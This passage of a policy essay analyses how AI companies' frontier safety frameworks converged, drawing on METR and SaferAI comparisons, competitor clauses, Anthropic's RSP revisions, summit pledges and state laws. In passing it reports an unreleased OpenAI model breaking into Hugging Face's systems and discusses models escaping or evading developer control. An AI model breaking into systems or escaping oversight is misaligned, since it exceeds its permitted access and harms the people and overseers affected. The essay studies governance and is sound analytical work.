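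| Tied developers that would have adopted anyway | Weakly tied developers that would have adopted anyway | Effect on tied developers | Effect on weakly tied developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 50% | 30 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The observed gap is 30 points in every row, so more precise data on who adopted cannot show which row is true. Researchers need evidence about what developers would have done without the community's influence. The ideal comparison group would be developers that the community could not have reached by any route, but the early frameworks were open to everyone. Researchers can instead trace individual cases. If a weakly tied developer had a similar policy before the community's proposals circulated, it probably would have adopted one anyway. If a developer showed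 no interest until a government asked, and the officials who asked had taken the idea from the community's researchers, the case for indirect influence is much stronger.

Even a perfect trace of influence would leave two difficulties. First, "without the community" is a vague condition. Other people might have proposed something similar a year later, and bringing adoption forward by a year is a smaller influence than making it possible. Second, shares of credit can add up to more than the whole effect. If the minister would not have asked without the community's advisers, and the developer would not have acted without the minister, then the framework depended on both, and the ministry and the community could each correctly claim the whole effect.

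## What the texts of the frameworks show

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that AI companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such policies two years earlier. It checked each framework for nine elements, including full elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate what it can do.

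| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
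| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) seven, and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) six. Naver and the chip maker NVIDIA have five each, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has four.

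The three elements that all twelve frameworks share are the ones that commit a company to the least. Almost any corporate risk policy includes some protections, assigns responsibility and provides for revision. Full elicitation, the rarest element, takes skilled staff and time. Conditions for halting development, the next rarest, could oblige a company to stop its own research. A company that wanted to look responsible with little effort or commitment would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a small company with few people to run tests.

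The list of elements favors the companies it was based on. METR drew it up in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the December summary still contains the phrase "all three policies". Those three companies have all nine elements by construction, so only the other nine companies' frameworks can be evidence for or against convergence. They contain 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%. That is still a large share, and G42, in Abu Dhabi, has all nine.

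The list also omits anything that appears in later frameworks but not in the first three. NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination among its risks, Cohere includes insecure code and the sexual exploitation of children, and Magic and xAI rely more than the others on numerical benchmark scores. If METR had started from Cohere's and NVIDIA's documents, Anthropic's policy might well have looked incomplete. Some companies therefore have low counts because they have a different idea of what the document is for.

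Companies could also have used METR's comparison as a checklist. It was public six months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, and it named the dangers that the first three frameworks covered. This possibility matters most for automated AI research, in which a model does the work of AI researchers and so speeds up the development of more capable models. By my count from METR's December table, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research.

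Governments had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for decades, so a company could easily have listed both without reading anyone else's framework. Automated AI research is a less obvious choice, yet Microsoft and Amazon both include it. That suggests they borrowed from an existing document, but it could have been Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework, or METR's summary.

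### Similar headings with unequal content

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much twelve frameworks commit their companies to. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median company has between eight and nine of the nine elements on METR's list, so a framework can include nearly all the expected elements and still score low on SaferAI's criteria.

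Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some scores depended on their judgment. Their criteria come from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. A low score mainly shows how far a framework is from meeting those criteria, and two companies with the same score may have quite different policies.

SaferAI's "peer ceiling" is a more useful figure for studying imitation. It combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one total, which comes to 54%, three times the median. A company could reach it by adopting the best published provision on every point. None has come close, so any copying was selective.

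The gap is widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. The ceiling and median are 54% and 21% for treating risks, 47% and 16% for identifying them, and 39% and 17% for analyzing and evaluating them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although governance ought to be the easiest part to copy, since appointing a risk officer requires no scientific advance. Anthropic scored 75% on this measure, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

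Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling predicts roughly this result, but some of it may have a more innocent explanation. A large corporation such as Microsoft has internal auditors whether or not its safety framework mentions them, and its staff may have seen no reason to describe them there.

The sections on thresholds have a similar gap between heading and content. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA signed, but METR found no capability thresholds in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If the frameworks all drew on the pledge, it influenced their outlines much more than their substance.

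Companies may also now have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. Under a 2025 California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes precise commitments riskier than vague ones. But most companies published their frameworks before the law existed, so the law can explain later revisions better than the original wording.

Even the developers with the strongest ties to the AI safety community disagree on substance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could therefore reach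 OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level with no counterpart at the other two companies, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

Although these companies are closely connected, their staff didn't settle on a common threshold for one of the main dangers, which counts against a strong version of the normative explanation. A weaker version is still possible, because members of a young profession can agree on which questions to ask long before they agree on the answers.

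### Shared wording and how to measure it

Frameworks that share an element can still word it differently. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all use "critical" for a level of danger, but they attach different consequences to it. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even during development. Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot reduce the risk. Amazon promises that the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards". METR's table records the same element in all of these cases.

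The thresholds for biological weapons are more alike. The frameworks from OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and G42 all cover a model helping someone with little training make a known kind of weapon, and a model helping create a new kind. Biologists could well arrive at this pairing independently, but some of the shared wording is harder to explain that way. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Microsoft's both contain the phrase "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and both use it about helping an expert. Microsoft also grades models as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model "medium" before it reduced its own scale to high and critical.

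The OpenAI text with the shared phrase is from April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its framework. Microsoft could have taken the phrase from OpenAI's published framework only if the phrase was already in the first version, from December 2023. The two companies are also close business partners, so their staff could have exchanged unpublished drafts.

One phrase could be a coincidence, so a proper study would count shared wording across all the frameworks. The usual method is to divide each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The researcher then calculates what share of the later document's sequences also appear in the earlier one:

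reuse = sequences in the later document that also appear in the earlier one ÷ all sequences in the later document

Microsoft's Critical threshold for these weapons is 33 words long and so contains 29 five-word sequences. Three of these fall within the seven-word phrase it shares with OpenAI's threshold, which gives a reuse score of about 10%. This is well below the score for an example of undisguised copying, Anthropic's reuse of its own main threshold for biological weapons. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept a run of nineteen words from version 2.2, which gives the new definition a score of about 54%.

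The next step is to remove wording that came from a common source, such as a template. METR's *Published company policies*, an archive of the frameworks, also offers two example frameworks for developers to consult. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to other documents that a study should include: Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, a British government paper on safety processes, METR's page on the Seoul commitments, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These links also rule out strict independence in Google's case. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) had already described the company's work as "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks.

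Matches on stock phrases should also be discounted. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is standard language in security policy, so it can appear in two companies' frameworks even if neither company had read the other's. A researcher can give more weight to rare sequences, or subtract the overlap found between similar documents whose writers had no contact. Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in 2025 and OpenAI published a document with the same title in 2026, but the match is very weak evidence of copying because all three words are so common in this field.

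Counting exact sequences misses paraphrase, and a company's lawyers may rewrite anything they borrow. Software that compares the meaning of sentences would find more of these cases, but it would also flag sentences that are alike only because two companies had the same thought, so researchers could again mistake functional convergence for imitation. Exact matches are therefore better evidence of imitation, though their absence does little to rule it out. Twelve frameworks make only 66 pairs, so a researcher could check every important match by hand.

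### The competitor clause

Some companies' frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer judge its own risk, or relax its safeguards, by reference to what rivals have released. The spread of this clause is more informative than the spread of capability thresholds, because nothing about catastrophic risk makes the clause inevitable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced it through successive versions of the frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They found it, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks they knew of in October 2025.

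| Date | Developer | Position on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | No clause |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | No clause |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
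| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | A model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
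| April 2025 | OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes the February sentence, but may still lower security if public models of similar ability have weaker security |

Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and within six months five other companies had something similar. The wording shows that the companies used two different designs, which suggests a more complicated history than simple imitation.

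Anthropic and OpenAI each set safeguards by their own thresholds, but include an exception describing when they could depart from those safeguards. A sentence in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also made its commitments conditional on what others did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead define danger by comparing a new model with what is already available. If a rival's model already gives the same help, the new model adds little and may never count as dangerous, so the company needs no exception. Williams and colleagues were cautious about including Amazon, because its "existing tools" may not include other companies' models.

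The choice of baseline affects which models count as dangerous. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed when a competitor releases something dangerous. Microsoft uses "currently available" tools, so its baseline changes with such releases, and the same model could count as dangerous one year and acceptable the next.

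The exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are the passages most likely to have been copied. Both allow the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer reaches a threshold without similar ones, and both require some public admission. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the United States government for regulation. OpenAI promises to announce the adjustment, to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports its claim. A commercial motive explains why a company would want permission to relax its safeguards, but not why it would add conditions that make the permission harder to use. The shared requirement of a public admission therefore suggests that OpenAI's staff had read Anthropic's clause, although they might have added it anyway because they expected criticism. Hardly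 any of the wording is the same. Anthropic wrote "equivalent" where OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has "comparable", and "lower" where OpenAI has "adjust".

The case for copying among the four companies that published in February 2025 is weaker. They published so close together that they probably couldn't have worked from each other's finished texts. They could have read Anthropic's October 2024 version, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon didn't adopt its design. Meta also had its own reason to count a model as critical only when the catastrophe depended on that particular model. It was known for releasing models that anyone could download and modify, and this rule made that practice easier to defend.

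Shared incentives explain much of the rest. Safeguards cost money and delay releases, and no company wants to accept that while a rival ignores them. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks gives this reason explicitly. But if commercial pressure were enough, xAI should also have a competitor clause, and it isn't among the six companies that do. Perhaps a company needs such a clause only when its other commitments are demanding. Five of the six companies with all nine of METR's elements have a clause, as does Amazon with eight. The exception is G42, which has all nine elements but no clause that the GovAI researchers identified.

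Anthropic and OpenAI defend the clause by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without them. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's refusal may not make anyone safer. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would first have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without determining whether the model had passed the threshold for them.

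Even a correct assessment of the rival might not be enough, because the terrorist also has to know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Other dangers grow with each additional model. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the risks are independent.

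Once several companies have competitor clauses, the clauses can also lead to further convergence. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second can use its clause to relax its own, and a third can then cite both. In effect, the companies have given themselves written permission to imitate each other, mostly by lowering their safeguards. Williams and colleagues contrast this with a principle in European transport regulation that also compares a new system with existing ones but requires the new one to be at least as safe overall.

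Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision doesn't fit a simple account of imitation. The company removed its broadest sentence about rivals, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept their clauses about rivals. But Google DeepMind still wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

### Anthropic's version 3.0 as a test

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 provides an unusual test of imitation, because companies that imitate Anthropic should make similar changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that sentence.

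Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, protection of model weights against theft by governments now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on its models' risks and a published list of safety goals.

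Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strict commitments, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did less. The new one starts from more modest commitments, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They welcomed the promise to match competitors' better safeguards. The loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it might have, because the old competitor clause had already made that commitment conditional.

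Anthropic's promise to match rivals varies with the circumstances. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most demanding terms apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own models until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

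Anthropic also softened the retreat somewhat in April 2026, when it added a statement that it might pause even in circumstances the policy doesn't list. It called this mostly a clarification. By July it had published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, so researchers who ask whether another company copied it now have to specify the version.

Williams and Freund wrote that many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worried that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments. In the post announcing that version, Anthropic (2026) itself said that its original policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events fits that claim, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and the order would be the same if all three companies had drawn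 on METR's idea.

Google DeepMind published its next version on April 17, 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post that it later updated, describes the main addition as "tracked capability levels", which require the company to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded sophisticated insiders in 2025 from the threats its main security standard had to cover. Google's staff knew of Anthropic's policy, since they linked to it, but they did not follow it on these points.

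OpenAI also didn't follow Anthropic in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its list of risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, and wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and therefore required stronger safeguards.

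Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing some training and holding back a model when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of working through a fixed list of controls. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, but engineers in other industries have long used safety cases, and the break-in gave OpenAI reason enough to want better evidence.

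These responses count against the idea that Google DeepMind and OpenAI simply copy whatever Anthropic does, but they are a weak test of the wider claim. Both companies employ many safety researchers and have less need of a model to copy than almost any other developer. Google DeepMind may also have finished most of its revision before Anthropic published. A company with few specialists that had relied on Anthropic to define a proper framework would be much more likely to follow its changes in either direction.

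The reasoning behind version 3.0 has spread more widely than its provisions. After suspending work on its most capable models in September 2026, OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that cautious companies wouldn't suffer commercially. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, describes this proposal, which closely resembles Anthropic's argument about collective action. But Google DeepMind had written in September 2025, five months before version 3.0, that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. Competing companies have good reason to notice this problem independently.

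## What the timing shows about government requests, summit pledges and law

All twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared had published one by March 2025, months before any law required it. But governments had been asking AI developers for safety promises since July 2023, and their requests grew more specific. The table lists these requests alongside each company's first framework.

| Date | Governments | First frameworks |
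|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make commitments at the White House | |
| September 2023 | The UK asks leading developers for their safety policies | Anthropic (September 19) |
| October 27, 2023 | The UK publishes the answers, days before the Bletchley summit | |
| December 18, 2023 | | OpenAI |
| May 17, 2024 | | Google DeepMind |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | |
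| Summer 2024 | | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Paris summit (February 10–11), the deadline set at Seoul | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) |
| By March 2025 | | NVIDIA |
| July 10, 2025 | The EU Code of Practice appears | |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves SB 315 | |

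### The White House and Bletchley requests

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect model weights and to report what their models could and could not do. Safety frameworks include these measures, but the companies did not commit to particular safeguards based on test results. Anthropic went well beyond the commitments two months later, when it published an if-then policy that linked test results to required safeguards.

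In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she asked about, starting with "responsible capability scaling". This is essentially an if-then commitment to slow or pause work, and its name is very close to the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The UK Government said in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that several companies were already putting the practice into action, and that its list was a point of reference, not mandatory policy.

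In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' answers against 42 practices the government had recommended. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%. Amazon and Meta scored lowest, at 58% and 48%. Only Anthropic had a published policy on capability scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

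Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had now responded to both governments, yet none published a framework for another fifteen months. The UK had asked companies to describe their policies, which they could do by describing whatever they already had. Evidently, a government request wasn't enough to make these three companies write a framework, even when the request named that practice.

### Did Anthropic prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

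Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic's, which fits. Google DeepMind's came out after 241 days, or about eight months, which is longer than "a few months" usually means. It was published four days before the Seoul summit opened.

Both companies had started work much earlier. OpenAI (2023) told the UK government on October 26, 37 days after Anthropic published its policy, that it was developing a framework for risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. It also described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that approved the release of the most capable models and had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI noted that the board had some of the features people discussed as part of responsible scaling policies.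 GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so OpenAI had part of the process before it could have copied Anthropic's policy.

In its statement, OpenAI also explains that it avoided the name Responsible Scaling Policy because better algorithms can make a model's abilities jump without any increase in scale. The surviving text seems to have been edited later, since it uses the name Preparedness Framework, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues knew the unfinished document as the Risk-Informed Development Policy. Either way, OpenAI's staff knew the competing idea well enough to object to its name.

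Google DeepMind's answer to the UK, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), was more detailed. It described a set of risk categories the company was exploring, with recommended protections for each. Staff would place a model in a category before training by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training they would check that it wasn't doing much better than predicted. Afterwards they would apply the protections for its category unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. The scheme was fairly well developed for a company that had had five weeks to react to Anthropic's policy, so some of the thinking probably predated that policy.

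A year later, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that its framework broadly followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The term was the UK government's, but DeepMind could have taken the idea from Anthropic, the government's letter, or METR.

The Seoul summit explains the date of Google DeepMind's framework better than Anthropic's example does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws and pledges, suggests that the Seoul commitments were negotiated with the companies in the preceding weeks. If so, Google knew that it would soon promise to publish a framework. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers would publish theirs before the next summit "unless they have already done so". Google DeepMind published on the Friday before the Seoul summit,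 joining the companies that already had. OpenAI, which was one of them, described the new commitments as aligned with "steps we have already taken".

Anthropic's claim is therefore stronger for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. Even for OpenAI, the dates are at least as consistent with Anthropic speeding up existing work as with Anthropic prompting that work. Google DeepMind might have published at about the same time without Anthropic's policy, if the summit had still asked for frameworks. But the UK government had presented capability scaling as something companies were already doing, and without Anthropic's policy it would have had much less to cite.

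### The cluster around the Paris summit

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies committed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". Neither earlier request had included both a specific document and a deadline. Three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already published frameworks. Of the other thirteen, Naver published one within months and six more did so in February 2025.

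The documents show how closely some companies worked to the deadline. The summit opened on February 10, and the file name of Amazon's framework contains the word "final" and the dates February 7 and February 9. xAI dated its draft February 20, nine days after the summit closed.

Nine companies published their first framework in the eighteen months after the Seoul summit, at least six of them in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. If each company had picked its month independently, with every month equally likely, the chance of six or more publishing that month would have been about two in a million. So the companies did not simply publish whenever their own work was ready, as they would have under functional convergence. Cohere and Meta published in the same fortnight, though Cohere's business models and Meta's largest models are unlikely to have approached a dangerous ability at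 the same time.

Imitation doesn't explain the pattern well either, because it should speed up as examples accumulate. By March 2025 a latecomer had twelve published frameworks to copy, four times as many as METR had found the previous August. Yet METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies, and eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework that METR counted.

The Seoul deadline clearly influenced when companies published their frameworks, but it may not have coerced them. Signing was voluntary, and the commitments created no inspector or penalty. They also allowed companies to change their approach as long as they explained why. The pledge still fits DiMaggio and Powell's broad definition of coercion, but it is much weaker than a legal requirement.

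Signing was also voluntary, so companies that already intended to write a framework had more reason to sign than companies that disliked the idea. This difference may explain some of the link between signing and publishing. Magic published its framework in the summer of 2024, although it was not among the original sixteen signatories. The update log for the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories only on February 7, 2025. Magic may have agreed to the pledge before then, but its framework is hard to describe as a response to a deadline it had not publicly accepted.

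Of the thirteen original signatories that still had to publish a framework, seven (54%) did so, and six never published one that METR would count. Those six should have published too if signing merely reflected an existing intention, or if the pledge had real force. The result suggests pressure that a company could resist without much trouble.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already kept the promise, so neither had to publish a framework that month, but both released documents before the Paris summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported on February 4 that Google DeepMind had published a second version of its framework. OpenAI issued a progress report for the summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). A summit attracts ministers and journalists, and a company that wants credit for its safety work has good reason to publish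 while they are paying attention. Part of the February cluster may have the same cause, which would make the summit an opportunity for publicity as well as a source of pressure.

The strongest evidence for pressure comes from comparing the same companies over time. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft responded to three government initiatives in under a year. Two let the companies decide what to write and when, and no framework followed. The third specified both, and all three companies published frameworks in the month of the deadline. By then models were also more capable and the companies had earlier frameworks to work from, but those changes were gradual and would have made it easier to publish in October 2024 as well.

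If the companies published mainly because of the summit, few should have updated their frameworks afterwards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists update dates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but for only one of the nine companies that followed them, xAI. The coercive explanation predicts this pattern, but most of the nine had had less than a year since Paris to make updates, and a company whose models had not changed much may have had little to update.

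Companies may also have been anticipating new laws. The EU had enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the one he signed a year later. A developer could reasonably have published a framework in early 2025 to prepare for the next bill or to make it seem unnecessary. Anticipated coercion of this kind may well have influenced the decision to publish, but no legal deadline fell in February 2025.

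### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models for the same duties. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Because these duties are broad, the EU added a Code of Practice detailing how companies can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act another way.

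The Code asks signatories for a safety framework with risk tiers for each serious danger. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code covers large-scale manipulation as well as the dangers common in company frameworks. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. From August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

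California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its duty to publish a framework applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company:

- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice
- defines thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
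- reduces the risks, and reviews whether it has done enough before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators, if it does
- protects model weights, responds to safety incidents and updates the framework
- makes sure that staff follow the framework
- manages risks from models used internally, including a model that evades oversight.

The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human control, or by escaping its developer's control. The law requires a company to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company can satisfy this part by describing thresholds it chose itself. Once the framework is published, though, the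 company must follow it, and California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law, but the final text adopts California's tests for company size and for what counts as a catastrophe. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same outline but requires outside evaluation. The evaluators must report where a developer has failed to comply and can face penalties themselves.

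For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. California's fine would matter little to a large company, so any pressure from the state's law probably depends more on the publicity of a lawsuit.

None of the American laws prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model. An early version of the RAISE Act did, but New York's legislators removed that provision. The voluntary Seoul commitments were stricter on this point, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. However, the state laws are stricter in that a government can enforce them.

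The laws also apply to few companies. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI and counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher. Developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, and Anthropic publishes a document to meet these laws even though none of its models was on the list. A small developer such as Magic or Cohere could still fall below the revenue limit. American law mostly applies to companies that had already published a framework, so it can do more to preserve frameworks than to spread them.

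### How company policies shaped the laws

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws", and it now cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as evidence that they did. It also proposed a Frontier Model Transparency Framework to legislators in 2025, while states were debating their bills. In CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges, that proposal and the Seoul commitments were the least demanding.

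Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the content of the laws supports much of it. California requires companies to describe the three elements that all twelve company frameworks share. It does not list conditions for halting deployment or development, which fewer frameworks included. Legislators largely required what companies already did. CSIS similarly found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

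Companies also lobbied over the content, so the resemblance partly reflects their power to block provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the later bills CSIS compared includes this requirement. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. CSIS suggests that once California had a version that could pass, other states quickly moved towards it, so legislatures may also have been imitating a successful example.

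CSIS calls the process coevolution. Companies, officials, academics and nonprofits worked on several of these documents at the same time, and some individuals worked on more than one. CSIS also rejects the idea that Europe exported its rules to the United States, partly because a US executive order of October 2023 had already set the 10²⁶ threshold that most state bills use. CSIS seems right about the order of events, but "coevolution" can make the influences sound more equal than they were. Anthropic's policy existed before any government asked for such a document, and the three laws came years later.

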